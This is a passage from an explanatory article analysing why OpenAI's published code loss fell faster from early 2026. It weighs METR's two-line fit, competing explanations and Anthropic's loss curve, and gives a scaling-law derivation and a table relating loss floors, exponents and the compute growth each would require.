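METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, plotted these losses against the models' release dates. METR's Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

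Extending the earlier line would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.02 in the nine months after the break, but on METR's second line the loss fell by about 0.12. This trend over time failed within a year, whereas OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4, which also predicted loss on the company's code, held over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and that the figures may not account for this. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code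 in particular. Ivanov's results for open models weaken this objection, because they were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

On 4 December, Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

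Two measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own index, show no break at the time of the acceleration. Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ not only in loss but also in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning at length, and progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its reports.

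This would explain the mismatch but not the faster fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user offers a simpler explanation for the faster fall and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that it had not yet put into a larger run. The user calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It fits the timing well, since OpenAI's loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

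### Moving along the curve or shifting it

A developer can lower the loss by spending more compute, which moves a model along its scaling curve. Better data or methods shift the whole curve, so that the same compute gives a lower loss. Let $G$ be the factor by which such improvements multiply the value of compute, compared with an older recipe. If the reducible loss follows a power law with compute exponent $\gamma$, then

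$$L-E=k\,(GC)^{-\gamma},$$

and its rate of fall over time is

$$-\frac{dL}{dt}=\gamma\,(L-E)\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt}+\frac{d\ln G}{dt}\right).$$

The slope of loss against date therefore combines the exponent, the distance to the floor, and the growth of compute and efficiency. One loss and one date for each model are not enough to separate them. If compute and efficiency together start growing seven times as fast, the loss falls seven times as fast even though the exponent hasn't changed.

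The table shows how much $GC$ would have to grow for the loss to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, a level that OpenAI has reached. Nobody outside the company knows the loss floor for its code, so the table uses three possible values. It also compares Liu and Gore's compute exponent of 1/6 with 0.10, roughly the value implied by a size exponent of 0.34 and Cagnetta and colleagues' WikiText exponent of 0.14.

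| Assumed floor | Growth needed if $\gamma=1/6$ | Growth needed if $\gamma=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 11 times |
| 0.4 | 8 times | 33 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times | 750 times |

Whether delayed scale-up and accumulated research are enough depends on where OpenAI falls in this table. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the research's contribution. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of the open recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models a 3.7-fold increase. If these gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or about 3.5-fold every two years. With a floor of 0.2 and an exponent of 1/6, two years of accumulated research would be almost enough by itself. With a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.10, OpenAI would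 also need more than 200 times as much compute.

The figure of 3.5 is only a guide, because Patel and Han used budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, far below those of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's unpublished methods may have improved at a different rate. Patel and Han also compared models by benchmark scores, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different corpora.

Some improvements help large runs more than small ones, which also changes the exponent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and by 4 at $10^{25}$. If this multiplier grows as a power of compute, it grows as $C^{0.11}$, and an exponent of 1/6 becomes 0.185. Small runs with the old design would not reveal this change, and a derivation that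 applied to the old design would give the wrong slope for the new one.

Even a correct derived exponent would therefore be of little help to someone who has only the published curves. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. With an exponent of 1/6, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 3 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.4 and 17 times as much if it is 0.6. Turning either figure into a date requires a forecast of how fast compute and efficiency will grow. If we simply extend METR's two lines, the same improvement would take about five months at the recent rate or nearly three years at the earlier one.

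Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show how much of the faster fall came from larger runs, but it would not measure the exponent, because each point would come from a different recipe. To measure the exponent, outsiders would need OpenAI to publish the losses of several small runs for each recipe, like the runs behind its GPT-4 forecast. They could then check whether new recipes change only the coefficient and floor, as Liu and Gore predict, or the exponent as well.
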